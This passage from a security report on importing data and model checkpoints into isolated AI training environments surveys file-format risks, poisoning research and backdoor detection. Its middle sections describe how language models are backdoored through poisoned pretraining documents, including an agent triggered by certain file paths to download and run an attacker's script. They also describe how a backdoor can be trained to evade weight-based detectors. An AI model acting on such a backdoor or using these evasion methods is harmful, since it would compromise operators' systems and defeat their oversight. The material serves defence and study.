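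*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2026) provides the most discouraging evidence on scanners. The researchers looked for every route by which five major AI frameworks load pickle files and found 22, of which existing scanners missed 19 entirely. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and 89 per cent of these got past even the best scanner. The researchers were searching for gaps, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary attackers succeed. But a well-funded attacker would search in the same way, and designers of an isolated training environment have to plan for such attackers.

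In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that connected back to an attacker's machine when loaded. The site's scanner had not flagged them because it checked for dangerous functions only after reading a complete, valid file. Python's loader runs each instruction as it reads it, so malicious code in a broken file can run before the loader reaches the error. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved the scanner. PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open the two models, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a working campaign.

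A guard would have stopped those two files because they were broken, and a guard blocks whatever it can't finish checking. The scanner reported an error but raised no alarm. Scanning is still worth doing on the low side, where it removes known attacks with little effort, but it is too weak to justify letting a pickle file through to the high side.

Pickle files remain common. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025 about 45 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file. Ohayon and colleagues report that over two recent quarters users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files and about 900,000 safetensors files.

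### Checking a safetensors file

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file is the tensors' raw numbers, one tensor after another. The file contains no instructions, so loading it means reading the header and copying numbers into memory.

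A verifier for this format would confirm all of the following:

1. The file has at least eight bytes, and the header length they give is below a set limit and fits inside the file.
2. The header is valid UTF-8 text that starts with an opening brace, with only spaces after the closing one.
3. The header is a single JSON object in which no name occurs twice.
4. Each tensor's entry has exactly three fields, for number type, shape and positions.
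5. The number type is on a short list.
6. The shape consists of whole numbers, none of them negative, and has no more than a set number of dimensions.
7. The shape multiplied by the size of the number type gives a whole number of bytes, without overflowing the arithmetic, and equals the end position minus the start position.
8. The first tensor starts at position zero, each later one starts where the one before it ends, and the last ends at the last byte of the file.
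9. The optional block of free-text metadata is missing or contains only listed entries.
10. The names and shapes are the ones that the model's architecture requires, with none missing and none added.
11. Every floating-point value is an ordinary number, not infinity or the special value "not a number".
12. If the checkpoint is split into several files, each tensor is in exactly one of them.

The reference loader already does part of this. Its source code, safetensors' *tensor.rs*, limits the header to 100 million bytes and makes the size and position checks in items 7 and 8. It does not compare the tensors with an architecture or check their values. The safetensors description also requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but the loader's check for one is commented out in version 0.7.0. A guard can safely be stricter than the loader in a case like this, but a guard that is looser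 than the loader is dangerous.

Take a file with a single tensor called "w" that has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, with two bytes for each value. It has 16,777,216 values, so its data must fill exactly 33,554,432 bytes. The header is:

`{"w":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[4096,4096],"data_offsets":[0,33554432]}}`

That is 70 characters, which the saving program pads with two spaces to reach a multiple of eight. The file must be exactly 33,554,512 bytes, with 8 for the length, 72 for the header and 33,554,432 for the data.

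If an attacker changes the shape to 4,096 by 4,097, the tensor requires 33,562,624 bytes, which doesn't match the start and end positions, so the verifier rejects the file. If the attacker also corrects the end position, that position is beyond the end of the file, and the verifier still rejects it. If the attacker then adds 8,192 bytes of data, the file is valid, and only the comparison with the architecture catches the extra column.

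The values themselves are easy to check. A two-byte number has 65,536 possible patterns, so a tester can try every one. In BF16, the type in the example, 256 of them stand for infinity or "not a number". The 100-megahertz circuit from the previous section would check a trillion values in just under three hours. The check has to allow for some older checkpoints, which store infinities on purpose as masks, and for compressed models, which often pack several small numbers into one byte, where every pattern is legal.

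The header is the only awkward part, because it combines JSON with length fields. With transform and verify, the operator can avoid sending it. If both sides of the boundary hold the same list of tensors for a known architecture, the converter can send only the numbers, in the order of the list. The verifier then only has to count bytes and check values, and the high side writes its own header. This works for any architecture the operator has approved in advance, but each new architecture needs a new list.

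### The 2023 review and what changed afterwards

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that Hugging Face, with the research group EleutherAI and Stability AI, ordered an outside review before making safetensors their default format. Two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) list ten findings in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. They rated three as medium severity, three as low, three as informational and none as high, and could not rate the remaining one.

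One medium-severity finding was that the loader didn't check the tensors' positions against the file size, so anyone could append data to the file. A single file could then be a valid model in both the safetensors and Keras formats, and two programs would load different models from it. To demonstrate this, the reviewers published their report as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive of such files.

Another was arithmetic overflow. A 64-bit computer that multiplies 4,294,967,296 by itself gets zero, because the true answer is one more than the largest number it can hold. An enormous tensor could therefore appear to need no space. The consequences were limited because the library is written in Rust, which stops a program when it tries to read outside its memory. The reviewers expected the flaw to cause crashes and did not find a way to take over the machine with it.

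By late April 2023 Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings, though not all by changing the code. The loader now rejects extra data and checks for overflow. For infinities and "not a number" values, Hugging Face only documented that the loader doesn't look for them. It also used documentation to address repeated names, although other programs that read the format may still interpret them differently. The tenth finding was that the loader accepts empty tensors. Hugging Face fixed this and then undid the fix, because PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors. The file layout still uses JSON and has no version number, although the reviewers had recommended changing both.

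The review supports a narrower claim than the title of EleutherAI's post makes. Two people reviewed one version of one library for a week and found a sound design with gaps that the developers mostly closed. The format has since spread. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that the developers handed the project to the foundation in April 2026. A supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* calls Safetensors a de facto standard for distributing open models.

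### GGUF, ONNX and Keras files

Three other formats are common enough that an operator will meet them, and all three hold more than weights.

The GGUF format came out in 2023 for running language models efficiently, often on ordinary computers. A file contains the weights, metadata fields and usually the tokenizer's vocabulary. In many files, the metadata includes a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text that the model reads. Templates have loops and conditions, so they are small programs. In 2024, a flaw in one popular loading library (CVE-2024-34359) let a malicious template run arbitrary code. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) recommends GGUF for sharing weights with metadata, but its description of the metadata as free of executable code is slightly overstated.

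The main GGUF loader, part of llama.cpp, has also had arithmetic bugs. In 2025 its developers fixed CVE-2025-53630, an overflow in adding up tensor sizes that could make the loader read and write outside its memory. In 2026 they fixed CVE-2026-27940, a similar overflow in the same source file that the first repair had missed. The reviewers found the same kind of mistake in safetensors, but llama.cpp is written in C++, which doesn't stop a program from overwriting its own memory. A verifier that checks the sizes with safe arithmetic would block files that exploit either bug before the loader opened them.

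ONNX files also store the model's architecture, as a graph of operators such as "multiply these two tensors". A file can refer to weights in other files by path. CVE-2025-51480 let a crafted path make the ONNX software overwrite files outside the intended folder. A verifier for ONNX therefore needs a list of permitted operators and should reject every outside path.

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, classify ONNX as unsafe because they were able to hide a malicious command in its metadata. But the command does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, so the attacker must also supply that program or trick the victim into running the command. The free-text block in a safetensors file would be unsafe by the same reasoning. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that used ONNX files, which fits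 the view that pickle is a much more urgent problem.

Keras, a framework associated with Google, has the worst record of the three. Its older files can contain a Lambda layer, which wraps an arbitrary Python function, and Casey and colleagues describe how an attacker can put malicious code there. Newer versions have a safe mode that is supposed to prevent this. CVE-2025-1550 let a crafted configuration file name Python functions for Keras to call during loading, even in safe mode. CVE-2026-1669 let a weights file refer to other files on the machine, which Keras would then read into the model. On an isolated cluster, a secret copied this way could later leave with the model.

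An operator can treat all three formats the same way. The converter keeps only the tensors and a short list of settings, such as the number of layers. The high side supplies its own chat template and architecture code.

### Disarming a checkpoint

Gilkarov and Dubin's *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (2025) applies content disarm and reconstruction, a technique that vendors sell for documents, to pickle checkpoints. Their program loads the file with a modified loader that checks each function call and its arguments against a policy. The loader blocks any call that breaks the policy and tries to continue with the rest of the file, whereas ordinary safe loaders stop. The program then writes whatever it recovered to a new file in pickle or safetensors format.

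They tested the program on 129 benign models for images, text and audio, and all loaded. They then tried 61 malicious files from Hugging Face. The program blocked every attack but recovered something loadable from only 19 files, or 31 per cent. Two older safe loaders also blocked every attack but recovered nothing.

The method's main advertised benefit is recovery, which is probably of little use here. A team that finds an attack in a checkpoint has no reason to want the rest of it, since whoever planted the attack could also have changed the weights. The useful result is that the method loaded all the benign models, but the two older loaders did too. The largest of these models was about 2.5 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of a large language model.

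Gilkarov and Dubin checked that models loaded but did not measure their accuracy afterwards. Copying weights unchanged from one format to another shouldn't affect accuracy, but accuracy can fall if a disarming program alters the weights, as some do to destroy data an attacker has hidden in them. Weights can hold a lot of hidden data because small changes to many of them barely affect the model. Gilkarov and Dubin's design includes a step to destroy hidden data, but they did not test it. The step relies on earlier work by Dubin that changes random bits or rounds the weights to fewer digits.

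Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, found a gentler method, which is to shuffle the weights. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two rows in one weight matrix and the two matching columns in the next doesn't change the function the model computes. Wood and Stringer found shuffles that move every parameter of a language model, whereas earlier methods moved less than two thirds. The shuffling disrupted every existing hiding technique they tested.

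In exact arithmetic, it does not reduce accuracy, but on real hardware, adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding slightly. Wood and Stringer found that this had a smaller effect than compression levels that practitioners call nearly lossless, and that the effect disappeared as they raised the numerical precision.

Hidden data is harmless until a program extracts it, and Wood and Stringer assume that the attacker gets a small extraction routine to run when the model loads. An operator who admits no pickle files and no outside model code has already blocked the usual ways to run such a routine. Shuffling then takes little effort and adds a second defence against an extractor that arrives in some other import. The shuffled file no longer matches the publisher's signature, so the operator must check the signature before shuffling. Shuffling preserves the model's function, including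 any harmful behaviour the model has learned.

### Does converting everything to safetensors solve the problem?

One possible policy is to convert every checkpoint to safetensors outside the boundary, verify it, and then give file formats no further attention. The argument for this policy depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

A safetensors file holds a model's weights, but the importer also needs the architecture, the code that specifies how to combine the weights into a working model. For well-known models, that code is already in standard libraries on the high side. For unusual ones, the publisher often puts Python files beside the weights, and Hugging Face's Transformers library will run them if the user sets an option to trust them. Verifying the weights file, however thoroughly, gives no protection against that code. The operator can switch the option off and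 have staff write their own version of the architecture, which usually takes an experienced engineer days, or can send the publisher's code through the same checks as any other imported software.

The state of an unfinished training run doesn't fit neatly either. Besides the weights, it usually includes a more precise copy of them and two running averages from the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights. For the tensor in the example, these three extra tensors take up 201,326,592 bytes at four bytes a value, six times as much as the weights. They are easy to convert, and the verifier can require each to have the same shape as the weights. In Adam, the most common optimizer, one of the averages is of squares, so the verifier can also reject negative values in it.

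The rest of the training state is a small assortment of values, including step counts, the learning rate schedule, random number settings and the position in the dataset. PyTorch normally saves all of it with pickle. A converter can copy these values into a record with fixed fields and a permitted range for each. Most importers don't need to import the training state, because a team that adapts someone else's model starts with a fresh optimizer. Only a team that moves its own unfinished run into the isolated environment needs the full state.

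Converting a pickle file is not safe by default, because a program must load the file to convert it. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the safetensors project's own conversion script used PyTorch's unrestricted loader, so a malicious checkpoint could take over the machine during conversion. They recommended a warning in the short term and a restricted loader, or removal of the script, in the long term. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message and counted the finding as resolved. These help a careful person running the script by hand, but they don't protect an automatic import pipeline, which will confirm every time.

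The converter should use a safe loader and run on a machine with no network connection, which the operator wipes after each checkpoint. An attacker who takes over the converter can still change the weights, just as they could change a dataset. But comparing the output of two converters works much better here than it does for web pages, because copying numbers leaves no room for judgement. Two independently written converters should produce bit-identical tensors, and any difference is grounds for rejecting the checkpoint. The operator can often avoid the risk by using the publisher's own safetensors version instead of opening the pickle file.

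The policy also assumes that the high side will load only the safetensors file. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers often leave the old pickle file in the repository after converting a model. They also found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle file of training settings, even though the developers of those models had published safetensors files. If an importer copies the whole repository, a loading program may open one of these pickle files without anyone noticing. The copy will also include tokenizer settings, often with a chat template. The remedy is to import a short list of named files and disable pickle loading on the high side. Disabling it requires finding every route by which the installed frameworks might still load pickle files, and Liu and colleagues found 22 such routes.

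No format check can establish the last premise, that a model in a valid file is safe to use. If an attacker trained the model to misbehave when given a particular phrase, its tensors would still contain only ordinary numbers.

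## Harmful content in correctly formatted files

A file can match its specification exactly and still cause harm. For example, the sentence "After each deployment, run the install script at this address" in a company's manual is ordinary advice if the company owns the address and an attack if somebody else does. Format verification accepts the sentence in either case because it is valid text. To distinguish the two cases, a checker would need information about who owns the address, who will read the sentence and what that reader can do. Guard builders have long known about this problem and use word lists, security labels and human reviewers to reduce it.

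### Word lists, labels and reviewers

A word list, often called a dirty word list, is a set of terms that stop a transfer if they appear in it. On exports, the list typically holds code names and classification markings. The filter catches every exact match but misses misspellings, synonyms and secrets described in ordinary words. It also stops harmless documents that contain a common word used as a code name. On imports, the operator would have to list the words an attacker plans to use, which usually only the attacker knows.

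A security label records how sensitive a piece of data is and who may receive it. The guard compares the label with the rules for the flow. A digital signature can bind the label to the data so that nobody can change either unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. Labels work between organisations that trust each other's staff. Web pages arrive without trustworthy labels, so the operator has to create labels that record where each page came from and which checks it passed.

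NIST describes human review as a substitute for automated filtering, or an addition to it, where software can't make the whole decision. Reviewers can judge meaning, but they get tired. Experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Operators of classified guards seldom publish error rates, so there is little public evidence on how often any of these three checks fails in practice.

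### How many documents an attacker needs

Most research on poisoning language models used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 15 billion tokens, which few attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

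They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

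The backdoor worked in models of all four sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens, but the extra clean text gave no visible protection.

The same pattern held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

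Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, however, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. The 13-billion-parameter model also trained on only 260 billion tokens, less than 2% of a 15-trillion-token dataset. The trend makes it plausible that a few hundred documents would be enough for a dataset that large, but the experiment did not test this.

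### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and followed it through the later stages. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it, so the attacker could change the script at any time without altering the model again.

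One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on Anthropic's own machines. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the malicious command. With this trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7 per cent of tasks with the largest model, 51.9 per cent with the middle one and 13.1 per cent with the smallest. A second trigger, a string of rare punctuation marks, succeeded on only 10.5 per cent of tasks with the largest model.

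The wording of the poison made a large difference. Imitation conversations in which an assistant responds to the file-path trigger with the command gave 3.2 per cent. The 92.7 per cent came from documents that presented the rule as a fact, in the style of forum answers, change logs and technical manuals. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training more easily overwrites a habit of responding than a belief.

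They also argue that such ordinary prose leaves filters little to detect. This seems too pessimistic for the full-sized attack. A rate of 0.1 per cent meant about 500,000 documents, all built around the same download command and web address, and a simple count of addresses would probably expose them. A smaller attack would be much harder to notice, because genuine installation guides repeat addresses too, but the one they tested was also much weaker. With 2,500 documents and the rare punctuation trigger, the agent produced the command on 1.4 per cent of tasks, in a single training run. The researchers did not try the file-path trigger with so few documents.

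The number of documents an attacker needs probably depends on the behaviour and the trigger, and 250 is not a general threshold. An operator has to plan for anything from a few hundred documents to several hundred thousand.

### Getting poison into the dataset

An attacker also has to get documents past the filters that dataset developers already use. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments posted on other people's websites would get through. They examined 181,857 pages from a public web crawl and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of the pages. About 72 per cent of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text. Of these, 5.5 per cent passed the usual filters for language, repetition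 and quality.

Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13 per cent for a randomly chosen page. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting tools. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would have to try only about 6,300, if the sites accepted every comment.

Graf and colleagues then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, and the models picked up the preference. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while a model with 709 million parameters kept under 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor. One possible reason, which neither group tested, is that clean fine-tuning data often touches on a general preference but rarely includes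 a backdoor's trigger, so it corrects the backdoor less.

### Looking for backdoors in finished weights

An operator who can't find the poison in the data can look for its effects in the trained model. The methods for doing this also apply to an imported checkpoint whose training data the operator has never seen.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a programme on this problem run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme's teams mainly used two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but becomes much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably more successful but takes far more computation. The programme also found that models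 develop faults by learning false shortcuts, so a detector may report a real weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved case, and they warn that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely.

Several newer methods are designed for language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on models memorising some of their training data. The scanner prompts the model with formatting markers from its chat template, which tends to make a backdoored model repeat pieces of the poisoned examples. It then picks out suspicious phrases and tests each one. A real trigger usually draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough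 to set off the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model with its original and measures how strongly the changes affect each token in the vocabulary. It then looks for tokens whose measurements stand out from those for harmless fine-tuned models. In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with users' wrong answers about capital cities, and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

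*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) uses a script to write a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. A language model reads the summary and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was meant to change, then flags any other change that affects security. The main backdoor in the tests made generated code send its web requests to a different address.

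| Method | What the defender needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner matching Microsoft's description, as cited by Khilar | The weights, and a safe place to run the model | 36 of 41 | None |
| Khilar's comparison of weights | A trusted original and about five harmless fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Bulut's one-page summary | A trusted original, 20 to 30 harmless fine-tuned versions and a statement of purpose | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |

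These rates come from tests under favourable conditions. Khilar's 14 cases were models with a few hundred million parameters, and Bulut's main tests used one with 270 million. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion. Khilar's and Bulut's methods also need a trusted original to compare with. An operator who imports an adapted version of a known model may have one, but an operator who trains from scratch on poisoned data will not.

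Other kinds of backdoor are harder to find. Microsoft notes that its scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and less well when it produces varied output such as insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. When the researchers tried the sampling idea behind this type of scanner, only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Bulut's reviewer found none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address, and none of 48 in adapters, which are small sets of added weights. It found 41 of those 48 when it instead read a list of changes in the model's outputs on six sample tasks. Running a suspect model in a sealed test environment therefore seems worthwhile.

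An attacker who knows the detection method can evade it much better. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty for showing the pattern the method relies on. The method recovered the trigger from none of them, although the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Bulut did not test such an attacker.

Khilar summarises proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, someone who constructs the weights can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can only supply training data, and Khilar cites an argument that an inspector can reconstruct any backdoor a model can learn from poisoned data. If that argument holds, a checkpoint from a hostile publisher is in principle a worse risk than a dataset with some hostile pages.

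### What the SL5 draft requires

The SL5 draft adapts several NIST controls to this problem. It requires a staging area under AC-4 that is physically separate from internal systems. Any data that fails screening goes into quarantine.

AC-4(15) covers screening for harmful content. NIST wrote it for malicious code and information unsuitable for release. Thiergart and colleagues extend it to poisoning attempts, jailbreaks (text meant to make a model ignore its rules) and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err). Screening has to cover everything an AI model might take in, including training data, test questions, code, configuration files, images and sound. Each organisation sets its own thresholds and applies stricter ones to riskier data. The detectors must also resist attempts to fool them, especially if the detector is a language model, because it has to process the hostile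 text to judge it.

AC-4(9) requires people to review quarantined data before anyone releases or rejects it. They may review all of it or a sample large enough to check that the detector works. The control requires human review only for data that the detector flagged or couldn't process. The draft's overview is stricter and keeps data in staging until the data has been through both automated detection and human review.

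The draft applies SI-3, NIST's control on malicious code, to adversarial content, so detectors need regular updates and a procedure for false alarms. A related control requires the organisation to keep samples of the attacks it finds and to record which detector version screened which data. When a better detector becomes available, staff can find the data that only the old one has checked. They also need a record of which models were trained on that data, because screening it again doesn't change what a model has already learned.

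Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available measures "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", so they list the feasibility of robust detection as an open question. They ask organisations to fund research on better detectors. Staging is still useful because screening can remove crude attacks and the operator can hold data there until better detectors exist.

### How much people can read

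Suppose a dataset has 10 billion documents and the detector flags 0.1 per cent of them, or 10 million. Reviewing these at one minute each would take about 167,000 hours, or about 83 person-years if a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Finishing within a month would require 1,000 reviewers.

Suppose also that an attacker planted 250 poisoned documents and the detector flagged every one. Each reviewer would read 120,000 documents a year, about three of them poisoned. People tend to miss targets this rare, and a forum answer recommending an install script doesn't look suspicious anyway.

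Reviewing a sample of the quarantine takes less work, but it only shows how many of the warnings are false. To learn what the detector missed, reviewers have to read documents that passed. If 250 poisoned documents are spread among 10 billion and the detector catches none, a random sample of one million has about a 2.5 per cent chance of containing at least one. Reading that sample would take over eight person-years. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the operator would have to sample about 120 million documents, which would take about 1,000 person-years to read.

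Sampling is much better at catching bulk attacks. If one document in 1,000 is poisoned, a sample of 3,000 documents has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one poisoned document, and a reviewer can read the whole sample in 50 hours. Operators can also test the detector by planting harmless imitations of poisoned documents in the staging area and counting how many it catches. The result applies only to the kinds of attack that the staff thought to imitate.

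### What else an operator can do

Stricter tiers make the most sense for fine-tuning data because there is much less of it. One person could read 100,000 examples in about ten months, and a team of ten could do it in one. Souly and colleagues found that a small number of poisoned examples also works in fine-tuning, so a full review is worth the time. But the review doesn't remove poison from the earlier stage. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor survived even though all the fine-tuning data was clean.

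Filtering by source means preferring publishers the operator trusts and using less anonymous text. Comments weaken this approach because strangers can post them on reputable sites. The operator could strip out comment sections, but this would lose a lot of informal discussion that helps a model learn how people talk. Limiting the dataset to a few well-run sources would leave too little text. Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in one large open dataset.

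Even an imperfect filter makes the attack harder. If it removes 90% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the dataset has to get 2,500 to the filter. An attacker who posts comments at random would have to try about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. This might deter a small group, but probably not the state-backed attacker in the SL5 draft.

Graf and colleagues also tried having a language model rewrite each document before training. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and from repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the false claims survived. The technique resembles converting complex files to simple ones, but a good rewrite keeps the document's meaning, which contains this kind of poison.

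Ordinary testing of the trained model gives almost no warning of a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for the clean model. The poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger. Backdoor scanners are a better use of testing time, and an operator should run them on every imported checkpoint. However, a clean result mainly rules out simple backdoors from attackers who didn't prepare for the scanner.

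Limiting what the model may do is the most promising defense because it doesn't depend on finding the poisoned data. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. A backdoored agent has to issue a command before it can do this kind of damage, whatever the trigger is. A command is short and structured, so a guard can check it much more thoroughly than a web page. The operator can allow a fixed list of commands, require a person to approve risky ones and run the rest with few privileges. The attack that Hu and colleagues built would fail in an isolated training environment, because the agent couldn't reach the attacker's website. The SL5 draft also confines experiments that AI models write and run to restricted environments, away from the systems that hold the most sensitive weights.

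These limits don't help when the harm is in the work itself. A backdoored coding agent could add a subtle flaw to a program while using only permitted commands. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned training data can plant such a flexible behaviour as durably as a fixed command. Until someone finds out, operators would be wise to review code from these agents as carefully as code from an outside contractor.

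## Allowlisting datasets and models by hash, signature and source

Screening cannot reliably separate poisoned files from clean ones, so an operator also has to decide whose files to admit. An allowlist for datasets and models can contain five kinds of entry, which differ in what they prove.

Hash and signature checks both rely on cryptography. A hash is a fixed-length number computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, the usual method, produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same one. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a particular file. Anyone with the matching public key can check it.

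| Entry on the list | What admission proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Format, such as safetensors | The file obeys the specification | Who made the file, or that its content is harmless |
| Exact file, by hash | The file is identical to the one somebody hashed | That the original was harmless |
| Signer | Someone with the signer's key approved these exact files | That the signer is honest and still controls the key |
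| Source, such as a web address or an account | The file came from there at the time of download | That the same people still run it, or that the content is the same as last week |
| Property, such as licence or country of origin | Somebody stated the property | That the statement is true |

Classified networks already use a kind of property list. They admit models based on national origin and a malware check, according to *An Air Gap Doesn't Remove the Supply Chain*, a sponsored article by Sonatype, which sells software for controlling such imports. The article adds that Section 6603 of the US defence act for 2026 deals directly with publicly available models in classified environments. But a weights file carries no reliable mark of its origin, and origin is hard to define when a company in one country adapts a model from another. A claim about a model's properties is therefore only as reliable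 as whoever vouches for it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes the voucher's identity in its wording for such claims: "model X has property P, as attested by identity A".

### A manifest for a billion files

A manifest lists each file with its hash. For a billion images, the hashes alone take up 32 gigabytes. That is 0.03 per cent of a 100-terabyte dataset, and an ordinary server can handle it. A small hardware verifier can't hold that much in its own memory, but a Merkle tree solves this problem.

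For example, the publisher of a dataset of eight images hashes each image, joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating the step leaves two, and then a single hash called the root. To check image 3, the verifier needs the hash of image 4, the combined hash of images 1 and 2, and the combined hash of images 5 to 8. The verifier hashes image 3, combines the result with those three hashes in order, and compares the final hash with the root. If anyone has changed the image or supplied a false hash, the two won't match.

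Checking one of eight images takes three extra hashes because eight is 2 to the power 3. A billion is just under 2 to the power 30, so checking one image in a billion takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, and the verifier permanently stores only the 32-byte root. Sending 960 bytes with every image would add 960 gigabytes to the whole transfer, about 1 per cent. An operator importing the complete dataset can avoid this by having the verifier compute the root as the images arrive in a fixed order. This takes very little memory, but it detects an error only at the end and doesn't identify the faulty image, so the images must be held in a staging area until the check finishes.

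Each hash at the bottom of the tree should cover an image together with its file name and caption. Otherwise an attacker could swap the captions of two images without changing any image's hash.

Two organisations can also confirm that they hold the same dataset by comparing their 32-byte roots. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) proposes this for the databases of known child abuse images that several charities maintain. If the roots differ because of one file, the organisations can find that file in about 30 steps by comparing hashes level by level down the tree.

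Transform and verify converts a file to another format, which changes its bytes, so the publisher's hash no longer matches on the high side. The operator has to check the publisher's manifest before conversion and make a second manifest of the converted files. The second manifest is only as trustworthy as the converter, which is another reason to compare the output of two converters. Weights that the publisher already distributes as safetensors files don't need conversion, so the high side can check them against the publisher's own hashes.

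### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because storing the images would be expensive for the publisher or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could exploit this cheaply. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different images at the old addresses. The list stays the same, so an operator who approves it is also approving any images those addresses later serve.

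For $60 a year per dataset, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each of the ten datasets studied. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as they intended 60 per cent of the time. They also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs of a real attack in two of the datasets and found none.

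Publishers can fix this by listing a hash of each image beside its address. At the time, only two small datasets of faces included hashes, and nearly all the scripts for downloading them ignored the hashes. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to *img2dataset*, the tool behind about three quarters of the download requests they saw, but users have to switch it on.

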